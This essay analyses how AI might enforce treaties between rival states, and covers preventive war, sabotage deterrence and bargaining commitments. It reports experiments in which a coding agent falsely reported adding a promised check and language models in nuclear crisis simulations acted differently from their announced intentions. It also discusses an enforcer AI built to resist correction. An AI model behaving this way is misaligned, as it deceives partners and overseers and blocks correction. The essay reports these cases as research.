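Governments aren't programs, so proposals for binding them rely on AI to stop people from breaking the promise. In the simplest version, each country keeps its own AI systems but trains them to refuse any order that would violate the treaty. Inspectors would need to check how each system behaves and confirm that the country uses the version they examined. They would also have to make sure that the country had no other way to violate the treaty, such as an unrestricted copy of the AI or a division of ordinary soldiers. The country could retrain or replace its systems later, so a promise not to attack would depend on a promise not to tamper with the AI.

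This could still help if tampering were easier to notice than preparations for an attack. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, peace at a share of 0.6 broke down because A could get 0.65 by striking first. If B were ready, A would get only 0.5. Suppose that A must disable its treaty-obeying AI before it can attack, and that B notices this in time with probability d. Breaking the promise is then worth

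0.65 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × d = 0.65 − 0.15d

to A, which is less than 0.6 once d is above one third. The same threshold applies to B, which would get 0.4 from peace, 0.45 from a surprise attack and 0.3 from a war that A was ready for. So the AI doesn't have to be impossible to alter, but altering it secretly has to be difficult. The warning also has to come early enough. If A can retrain its AI in an hour and B needs a week to prepare, noticing won't help B much.

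The two sides could instead train a new AI together and have it carry out the treaty. Clifton and the essay *Freeing Thucydides* both suggest a joint successor of this kind. Inspectors would have to watch the data, code and chips throughout training, because they might not be able to find a hidden instruction in the finished model. After training, whoever ran the data centre might be able to alter the AI. The designers could let it defend itself against changes, but then nobody could correct their mistakes. Handing over power to the AI would also require trust, since B might keep its forces after A had given up its own. The two sides could transfer their forces in small matched steps, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

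*Freeing Thucydides* also suggests joint custody of an AI's weights. For example, engineers could encrypt the weights and split the key so that each side's half was useless on its own. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had kept a complete copy. The two governments could still change the AI if both agreed, which would let them fix errors and update the treaty. But they would have to decide whether running it also required both halves of the key. If it did, a government that wanted to cheat could switch the enforcer off by withholding its half. If either half were enough, either government could use the enforcer against the other. Adding more countries would only change who has this power. If five countries held pieces of the key and any three could use it, three could turn the enforcer on the other two.

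An AI that controlled weapons could punish a breach by itself. Inspectors would have to examine the AI and look for hidden arsenals, factories that could build new weapons, and manual controls that bypassed it. Repair crews, chip suppliers and the countries that hosted its bases might find ways to influence it later. To restrain a great power, the AI would need to be at least as strong as one, so anyone who captured it would have a weapon that few others could resist. Instead of trusting B to keep the original promise, A would have to trust B not to take over the AI, and B could gain much more from doing that than from breaking the promise.

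An AI enforcer would still have some advantages over a human one. Engineers could test it in thousands of simulated disputes before anyone relied on it, and it wouldn't need a successor every few years. But the signatories would have to settle in advance who may repair or update it and what happens when they disagree.

### Contracts between AI agents

Researchers have started to test how binding promises affect what AI agents do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game for two AI players. Each player tries to cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares to reach a goal, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left.

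In the main version, the players can't swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for each other's later moves, so a player that has already received help may have an incentive not to return it. Each of six language models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, the players failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average, either because they chose not to or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

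Before some games, Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract that named the squares each would pay for. In one version, software made the payments automatically and reduced a player's score to zero if it couldn't pay. In another, a separate AI model reread the players' conversation at every turn and decided what they had agreed. These were the results on the boards where neither player could finish without the other:

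| Type of contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Enforced by code | 79% |
| In plain language, interpreted by an AI | 46% |

Players did worse with plain-language contracts than with none, although these contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones. Each player needed help with two squares, but a typical contract covered only one or two. Players with plain-language contracts seemed to treat them as sufficient and made fewer of the extra deals they needed. So a binding promise can still do harm if the parties overestimate what it covers.

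Which player gained from code-enforced contracts depended on which one needed help. On boards where one player could finish alone, the contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A powerful state might see little reason to sign such a contract unless the weaker side could pay it to do so. Players could make such payments in a third version of the game, where they signed contracts to share points. Many of the resulting deals were very unequal. On 39% of the boards where one player could finish alone, only one player received any points from the other.

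The researchers supplied the software that enforced every coded contract, so the experiment shows that some AI agents can use an enforcer well, but not that rivals could build one they both trusted. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and the players never met again after a game. Human experiments have had broadly similar results. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found that groups did better when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more of these than others.

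AI agents also break promises when they have nothing to gain. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, and they succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

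Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% of them to broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of code and later reported having done so, but the check was missing from the combined version. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. The agents shared a goal, so these weren't betrayals. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. A treaty among many countries could fail in the same way if it relied on AI agents that meant to comply but lost track of what they had promised. The successful pairs tended to make specific promises, such as who would edit which lines, and confirm them.

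### Simulated nuclear crises

Binding promises might also make conflict worse if states used them to make threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined threats and credibility in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two rival powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action. They didn't have to do what they had announced. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

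At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The players never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility made the conflicts escalate faster. If this held generally, it would be a serious objection to building better commitment devices, but the evidence comes from only three games:

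| Players | How far each trusted the other's signals | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with the lowest credibility went nuclear first. One high-credibility pair escalated quickly, while the other never went beyond nuclear signalling. The pairs also played different scenarios, so we can't separate the effect of credibility from the effects of the model and the scenario. Payne's explanation is that credibility helps only if the players are credibly committed to restraint. This is plausible, but three games are too few to establish it.

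The results on reliability are more informative for treaties. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than announced 70% of the time at intermediate levels. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against other models. With a deadline approaching, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games, sometimes against opponents that had expected it to hold back. So a model's record of keeping small promises, or of restraint in calm conditions, was poor evidence of what it would do when it was about to lose.

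The results are a poor forecast of how governments behave. The models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, whereas leaders have used them in war only in 1945. The models had no lives or cities to lose, and every game ended with a winner. The scenarios also pushed them towards risk. One included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

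The simulations do show how particular models handle these roles, which would matter if governments consulted them in a crisis. An adviser that never suggests a concession could keep a government from reaching a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Developers have since released more capable models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Running the same scenarios with newer models, and letting them sign agreements they couldn't break, would better test whether binding promises reduce escalation.

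### Whether governments would accept it

Even a reliable enforcer can't hold powerful people to their promises if they won't submit to it. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asks why rulers so often choose policies that make their countries poorer, when they could choose better ones and take a share of the gains. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient deal, regardless of who owns what at the start. Acemoglu argues that the theorem fails in politics because the state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state.

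Suppose a ruler takes 4 of the 10 units a country produces each year. If the ruler stepped down, output would rise to 15, and the citizens could pay the ruler a pension of 5 and keep 10. Everyone would be better off. But a former ruler has no power to collect the pension, so the citizens could stop paying and keep all 15. A ruler who foresees this will stay. The ruler could instead stay in office and promise to take less, but that doesn't solve the problem either, because the ruler could take more once people had invested.

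Acemoglu concedes that reputation can partly replace enforcement, since a ruler who seizes everything now will have less to take later. In his model, this restraint weakens when current output is too large, because the ruler gains more by seizing it. AI could also weaken this restraint if it suddenly made a country richer and increased what the ruler could seize now more than what the ruler would lose later.

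An AI enforcer might guarantee the ruler's pension. But the ruler would first have to give it power over the state and trust that nobody else would gain control of it. A government that handed its weapons to a treaty-enforcing AI would be in the same position. Its leader might also have personal reasons to refuse. If the leader's authority at home depends on commanding the army, the leader could lose power under a treaty that made the country safer.

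Recent statements and disputes suggest that governments would be reluctant. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. An enforcer that no human could override would violate this principle, but if each government could override it, it would bind nobody. Joint custody might satisfy the principle, because people would still control the AI together, though no government could change it alone.

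A dispute in the United States concerned a much milder restriction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). When Anthropic refused to relax its terms, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain. Two of the three judges upheld that decision in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate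 designation of the company unlawful.

A treaty-obeying AI would have to limit its owner in a similar way. It would reassure B only if A's government couldn't remove the limits at will, but a government that objects to a domestic company's influence over its AI would probably object even more to a rival country's. But the Anthropic case is weak evidence about treaties, because accepting Anthropic's terms wouldn't have restrained any foreign army, whereas a treaty would bind the other side too. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspectors at their missile sites in exchange for the same access to their rival's.

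Optimists reply, as *Freeing Thucydides* does, that leaders will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies by the time they have to decide. This is a good answer to the claim that no leader would ever entrust an army to AI, but a weaker one to the fear of losing control, since a leader can depend on an AI every day and still expect to be able to replace it. A leader might also trust a system that the country's own engineers built but not one that a rival helped to train, so the reply works better for treaty-obeying AI in each country's own forces than for a shared enforcer. If an army ran almost entirely on AI, few soldiers would be left to carry out an attack that the AI refused to make. But the people who could retrain the AI would have more power than any general has today, and the other side would need to know who they were and what they were doing.

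## Does AI shift power too fast for any deal to hold

It could take years to build an enforcer that rival governments trust. If AI shifts the balance of power before then, a government that expects to lose power will have to choose between war and peace without that enforcer. Powell's 2006 article explains why it might choose war even if it knows exactly what is coming and its rival would prefer peace. The rising side can't credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger, so the declining side attacks if the power it is about to lose is worth more than anything its rival can give it now.

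### A promise the stronger side won't keep

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide now and another worth 1 to divide later. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes and the war costs each side 0.1. A has a 0.7 chance of winning now, but B is getting stronger, and A's chance will be only 0.3 later. War now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. If A doesn't attack, B can give it at most all of the first prize. When they divide the second, B will offer only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

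The war gives B 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so both sides would prefer to split the two prizes 1.4 to 0.6 in A's favour. B would have to give A the first prize and 0.4 of the second. But when the time came, B could offer just 0.2 of the second prize, because A would be too weak to refuse. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B would have to offer 0.4 anyway, peace would be worth up to 1.4 to A, and A would have no reason to attack. A has a reason to attack only if its later chance of winning falls below 0.4.

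The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If the example has a third period with another prize of 1, war at the start is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2 to A. If A's chance of winning drops to 0.5 by the second period and stays there, the last two periods are worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 to A. Peace is then worth at most 1.9, even if B gives A the whole first prize, so A attacks. If A's chance instead falls to 0.6 in the second period and 0.5 in the third, the last two periods are worth 1.1 and peace is worth up to 2.1. B can compensate A for a slow decline as it happens, but may not have enough to compensate A in advance for a sudden one.

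Making war more destructive does less to deter A from attacking now because it also reduces what B must offer A later. In the two-period example, if war cost each side 0.2, attacking now would be worth 1.2 to A. But A would also be more afraid of war later, so B would need to offer it only 0.1 of the second prize, and A would still attack. A prefers peace only if war costs each side more than 0.4, and B then takes the whole second prize.

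### Who would attack, and when

In Delaney's argument, B is the country closest to superintelligence, and a rival might attack first if it expected its own chance of winning later to fall close to zero.

Not every rival would be so certain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure countries that feared its AI. They point out that a rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose A thinks the shift in power will happen with probability s. If it doesn't happen, A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and B later has to offer 0.6. Peace is then worth up to

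1 + 0.6 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 1.6 − 0.4s,

which is less than 1.3 only if s is above 75%. If the shift depends on three independent conditions, A has to be about 91% sure of each before it attacks.

That is reassuring as long as A stands to lose only part of a prize. Suppose instead that A expects B to conquer it after the shift and values that outcome at −1, but would lose only the prizes if defeated today. A would then attack if it thought the shift more than 19% likely, so a government that fears for its survival may go to war over a shift it considers improbable.

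Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-period example suggests a reason for the difference. Suppose B alone has AGI and a 0.9 chance of winning, but expects A to catch up and reduce that chance to 0.5. War now is worth 1.7 to B, while peace is worth at most 1.4. A stronger declining state can take more by force, but its rival still can't offer it more than the whole current prize. In the basic two-period example, a state with a chance of 0.5 or less would never attack, however far that chance was about to fall. If the future is longer, even a weak state may attack, because one period's prize is small compared with its total future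 losses.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, or it might discourage them from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

A state that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage the project instead of starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects the other to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others with AI would expect them to sabotage the attempt.

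*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such threats might escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. Countries might never have to carry them out if the fear of sabotage kept everyone from pursuing provocative projects. In Powell's terms, sabotage would prevent the shift in power. If A could reliably stop B's project, A's chance of winning would stay at 0.7, and A wouldn't need to trust B's promises about the future.

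This works only while A can find the project and damage it. B would want to hide its data centres, disperse them or put them underground, and A might decide to attack before B finished. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacks on it achieve less. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Resilience is the better policy if a lead in AI is less decisive than governments fear. If a lead is as decisive as they fear, a project that can survive cyberattacks may leave a frightened rival with only more violent options.

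A state also won't make threats over a danger it doesn't believe in. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China could follow American AI projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But influential people in China have been more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. China might not threaten sabotage in time if that doubt persisted, or might have to decide quickly how to respond if it suddenly faded.

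The two sides would also need to agree on which projects were too dangerous. Otherwise, A could threaten sabotage to hold back B's ordinary economic development, and B would have little reason to comply if it expected sabotage anyway. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. That would be less dangerous if it worked, but assurance would again require each side to trust the other's promises.

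### How much AGI would help in war

The case for preventive war weakens if AGI doesn't give its owner a large military advantage. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people exaggerate the advantage because they underestimate how hard it is to win a major war by being clever or fast.

Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist has to gamble. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals might have trapped the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble, but it could not have been certain of success. Weisiger also expects that a military AGI could have blind spots that enemies would find and exploit, particularly when it was new.

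There are also limits on how fast AI could shift military power. Swarms of drones might overwhelm a local defence, but in Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming and nets. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's main target, so an army using AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment and would be limited by what its factories could produce. Well-supplied defenders could also use AI, which might make them even harder to dislodge. In cyberwarfare, where Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people, a country can still disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

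Nuclear weapons are an even greater obstacle. James Fearon, whose model of war appears throughout these sections, wrote a chapter on them for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI won't let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear arsenal in one strike or build a perfect defence against it. An attacker couldn't test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random or deliver them in other ways. So even a country that AGI had made far richer and stronger couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

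In the two-period example, this puts the cost of war well above 0.4, so a nuclear-armed B deters A from a preventive attack. If A's own arsenal will survive B's rise, A also has less reason to fear conquest later. The argument is therefore strongest for a few well-armed states.

Weisiger's argument about conventional war depends on how large the gap becomes. He accepts that armies unprepared for modern battle can't fight an elite opponent, and cites the Iraq War as proof. If AI helped one country do 20 years of weapons research in two, a rival that started with a modern army might end up in Iraq's position. Having to manufacture the new weapons would slow the leading country down, but perhaps not enough to reassure its neighbours. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and his RAND co-authors advise the American military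 to look for ways to use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive opponents, decentralise command and resist cyberattacks. Deception and cyber resilience would also help a weaker country survive.

Leaders may act on a mistaken belief about AGI even if Weisiger and Fearon are right. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that if a government thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, the fear alone could lead it to attack. Weisiger likewise thinks AGI will be politically destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Some of those claims come from developers, who need to persuade investors and governments that the technology will transform the world.

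### Remedies and the promises they require

A remedy works best if it leaves A with some power that B can't later take away. If B can withdraw the benefit after becoming stronger, A is relying on the same promise it couldn't trust to begin with.

B could give A access to its most advanced AI. If the AI ran only on B's computers, B could cut A off in a crisis, so A would still have to rely on a promise that B can't make credible. B couldn't take back a copy that ran on A's own computers. In the two-period example, a copy that kept A's later chance of winning at 0.4 would be enough to prevent war. B would get 0.7, compared with 0.5 from fighting, so it would have a reason to share. But the copy would go out of date. If AI speeds up AI research, even a small lead could grow quickly, and A would have to rely on B to keep supplying new versions. Sharing would also spread the dangerous abilities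 that worry Fearon.

Some of this may happen through theft. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leading AI companies are far from being able to stop capable states from stealing their technology. He considers such theft a serious danger because the thieves may use the AI more recklessly. But he also expects it to keep other countries from falling far behind, which would make the shift in power smaller.

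During an agreed pause, A's chance of winning stops falling, and A remains strong enough to respond if B cheats. Each side may still be tempted to continue in secret, and RAND has described how the race between the United States and China could become a prisoner's dilemma. But B gains little by cheating if A can detect a secret project before it changes the balance. A pause therefore needs good monitoring, but it doesn't need a promise that would still bind B once B was dominant.

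When the pause ends, the shift that A feared can resume. A limit on the speed of progress might work better, because it could make A's loss of power gradual enough for B to compensate A for it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* proposes capping improvements in AI for a similar reason, to make war between people and AI systems less likely. B may also want a pause for its own safety. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

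Brundage expects a shortage of computing power to be the main thing holding other countries back. B could give A chips outright, and A could use them without relying on a further promise from B. But the chips would become obsolete, so B would have to keep sending more. Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement that B might accept more readily, in which B would keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If B broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

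In the two-period example, B promises A 0.4 of the second prize but could get away with offering 0.2. Cheating would gain B 0.2, so the prospect of losing chips worth more than that would keep it honest. If AI made everything at stake later ten times as large, the gain from cheating would be 2, and the older chips might be worth very little by comparison. B might also retake the chips by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on A, so B would have to strike A and the host at once. A would then have to trust the host to stand up to B instead of trusting B's promise.

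**Guarantees to the weaker side.** A promise to respect the weaker side's independence doesn't solve the problem, because the stronger side can't commit to keeping it. A government can stake its reputation on the promise, but voters may not punish leaders for deceiving a foreign rival, and a dominant country may not care what others think of it. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work well either, because an aggressive government would spend it too. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate everyone. Leaders who make an honest promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have the power to break it.

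Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more control over the use of force, but any such law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a sudden attack by AI weapons, which might involve no members of the armed forces and might be over in a day.

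B could instead build its AI to refuse to help attack A. Even if inspectors could confirm this, the AI's ordinary scientific work might lead to weapons that worked without it, or the AI might help develop a successor without this limit. B could also build an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Nobody has yet shown how to make a machine reliably judge whether an attack is under way, but the shield could still help if defensive strikes usually succeeded and unprovoked ones usually failed. A's safest guarantee may be one it already has, such as nuclear weapons that B can't find or destroy.

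### Whether the tools arrive in time

These remedies may come too late. Clifton warned that AI might make conflict more dangerous well before it made promises more reliable, and the same could happen with governments. Many methods for checking AI agreements need years of research, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware to enforce limits on what AI can do might also take several years. A government would then have to install the equipment and persuade its rivals to trust it.

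Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the volume that faster progress could be safer, because the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how advanced anyone else's AI is. She adds that AGI could eventually help governments predict how others will react in a crisis. Brundage thinks that racing is dangerous in itself because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps is mainly concerned with hidden information, but Powell's mechanism works even when both sides know everything. Faster progress could therefore shorten the period of uncertainty and still cause a preventive war, by making the shift in power too abrupt for B to compensate A. Kreps also assumes that governments can observe each other's progress, which a country with a valuable lead would have reason to prevent.

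Kreps and Brundage also differ on timing. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Governments might have time to develop and test new ways of verifying agreements on Kreps's schedule, but on Brundage's they would have to rely largely on existing methods, such as intelligence gathering and inspections.

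AI could also speed up work on the tools, since a system capable of designing new weapons might be able to design tamper-proof sensors or find flaws in a draft treaty. But the most capable system would probably belong to B, so A would need its own experts or AI to check that B hadn't hidden a weakness in the sensors. The tools might not have to work forever because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up may need protection only until it does.

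To judge whether the tools are likely to arrive first, it would help to measure how long a rival takes to match the leading country's best AI, and whether that delay is growing. If it stays at a few months, B has little time to turn its lead into weapons. If each new system helps B build the next one faster, the delay should lengthen. Military exercises could also show whether forces with the latest AI can defeat a modern army that has prepared for them, and how quickly factories can supply the weapons that made the difference. Better tracking of submarines or mobile missiles would be particularly worrying, because it would weaken the guarantee that nuclear weapons provide.

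Progress on the tools is easier to test in advance. Rival governments could install monitoring equipment in a few working data centres and let each other's experts try to defeat it. They could then compare how long a secret project could go unnoticed with how long it would need to change the balance of power. A pause would do little to protect A if detection took six months and a decisive lead took three, but A would still have time to respond if detection took a week.

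## Can AI settle who gets what

Even with reliable monitoring, binding promises, a stable balance of power and no secrets, A and B would have to choose a treaty. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that binding devices make many deals possible, but not which one the two sides will pick.

Consider a game in which A and B have 100 units to divide. Each asks for either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's demand. These are the results, with A's share first:

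| | B asks for 60 | B asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A asks for 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each can demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 60, the talks collapse. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 and get 50 each. Each side does best by demanding 40 if it expects the other to demand 60, and 60 if it expects the other to demand 40. So the game has two stable outcomes, and each side prefers a different one. The even split isn't stable, because either side could get 60 by raising its demand.

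There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random and neither can gain by changing its odds. If B asks for 60 with probability p, A expects 60(1 − p) from asking for 60 and 40p + 50(1 − p) from asking for 40. These are equal when p is 0.2, and by symmetry A also asks for 60 with probability 0.2. Both sides therefore ask for 60 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and the talks then collapse even though neither side is hiding anything. Each side gets 48 on average.

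A binding treaty to split the prize evenly would give each side 50. But A will sign only if it expects less than 50 without the treaty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that both players in a game like this may expect the other to back down. If each expects 60, no division of 100 can satisfy both. A player who expects less also has a reason to claim that it expects 60.

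### The race to commit first

A can remove the uncertainty by making its demand binding before B does. Once B sees that A can't accept less than 60, B can have 40 or nothing, so it takes 40. B would like to do the same to A, so each has a reason to hurry.

Locking in a demand works if one side clearly moves first, but it can fail otherwise. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too.

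Suppose each side in the demand game can lock in a demand of 60 before the talks, without knowing whether the other is doing so. If only one does, the other settles for 40. If both do, they get nothing. If neither does, they play the original game, which is worth 48 to each. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each locks in its demand about 23% of the time. The total risk of collapse rises from 4% to 7.7%, and each side's average share falls from 48 to about 46, so both would be better off if neither could commit early.

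More extreme commitments do more harm. A government might hold firm on a demand for 60, but it would probably back down from a demand for 90 rather than lose everything. If an AI let each side commit to 90 just as firmly, each would do so about 81% of the time, and the talks would collapse in about 65% of cases. Each side would get only 17 on average.

An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it learned that the other side's demand conflicted with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always help, because each AI might expect its rival to exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so might make an unconditional demand.

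These figures describe a close race. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that agreement is much easier when one developer is clearly ahead, because the other can see what the leader has chosen and adapt. Much therefore depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as commitment. If a government could lock in a demand in a minute but its rival needed a month to confirm it, clashes would be far more likely than if confirmation were instant.

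### Lotteries, fair shares and second chances

A and B could toss a coin to decide who gets 60 and who gets 40. Each would get 50 on average, as long as something bound the loser to accept the result. But a side that expects to get 60 anyway will refuse the coin toss for the same reason it refuses an even split. The stronger side may also want a weighted coin, and then the two sides have to bargain over the odds.

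They could also agree on a rule of fairness, but reasonable rules lead to different deals. In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B. One rule divides the 20 units saved by peace equally, which gives A 60 and B 40. Another divides the whole prize of 100 equally, which gives each 50. If A's AI follows the first rule and B's the second, and each refuses anything less than its fair share, their demands add up to 110. They then fight, even though each would accept any deal it considered fair.

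Torges explains why an AI might refuse in this way. An agent known to reject unfair offers is harder to exploit, so training could reward the habit, or an AI could pick it up by imitating people. Two AIs trained separately could then learn different standards of fairness, as people seem to. In experiments Torges cites, one person proposes how to share a sum of money and another can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

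More capable AIs might be able to reason their way to a shared rule, but the choice of rule is also a dispute over shares. In the example, A gets 10 more units under the first rule than under the second. Torges therefore thinks that today's developers may find it easier to agree than their AI systems would later, because the developers don't yet know which rule would favour them. Similarly, two governments could agree on a procedure for dividing the gains from AI before either knows who will lead. That becomes harder as the likely winner becomes clear.

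A third remedy is to give the parties another chance. Clifton suggests layers of conditional promises, so that if the first demands clash, the parties move to a second procedure, and to a third if that fails. But a second round can change how they bargain in the first. Suppose A and B play the demand game again after a clash. The second game is worth 48 to each, which is better than conceding and getting 40, so both will ask for 60 in the first round. The outcome then depends entirely on the second round, and the risk of collapse is still 4%. If both could commit to bargain in the first round as though there were no second, the risk would fall to 0.16%.

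### Making a clash less destructive

Safe Pareto improvements generalize that last idea. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how the bargaining will go.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to send an army. If both send armies to claim it, a devastating war follows. The two governments could instead order their commissions to send no armies, but to treat a clash between unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same demands as before, but nobody would die if those demands clashed.

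In the demand game, suppose A and B find a way to get 30 each, instead of nothing, if the talks collapse. They tell their negotiators to keep bargaining as though a collapse would still leave both sides with nothing. The negotiators still ask for 60 with probability 0.2, the talks still collapse 4% of the time, and each side's average rises from 48 to 48 + 0.04 × 30 = 49.2.

If the negotiators took into account that failure would now hurt them less, the result would be worse than doing nothing. Asking for 60 would be less risky, so each would ask for it half the time. The talks would collapse in 25% of cases, and each side would average 45. The improvement depends on the negotiators behaving as if failure were still as bad as before.

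Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore need two assumptions about the negotiators. First, the negotiators ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, so removing such options changes nothing. Second, they play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the labels and the real consequences differ. The governments must also make their instructions public, binding, and conditional on the other side giving matching ones. Otherwise, one side could send an army against an unarmed rival.

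A human negotiator who knows that a clash will do little harm may find it hard to act as though it meant war. Developers might be able to build an AI that really treats such a clash as being as bad as war, and let the other side inspect it. But a government that expects a clash to do little harm might also choose a more demanding AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and researchers haven't yet settled how to define or guarantee this.

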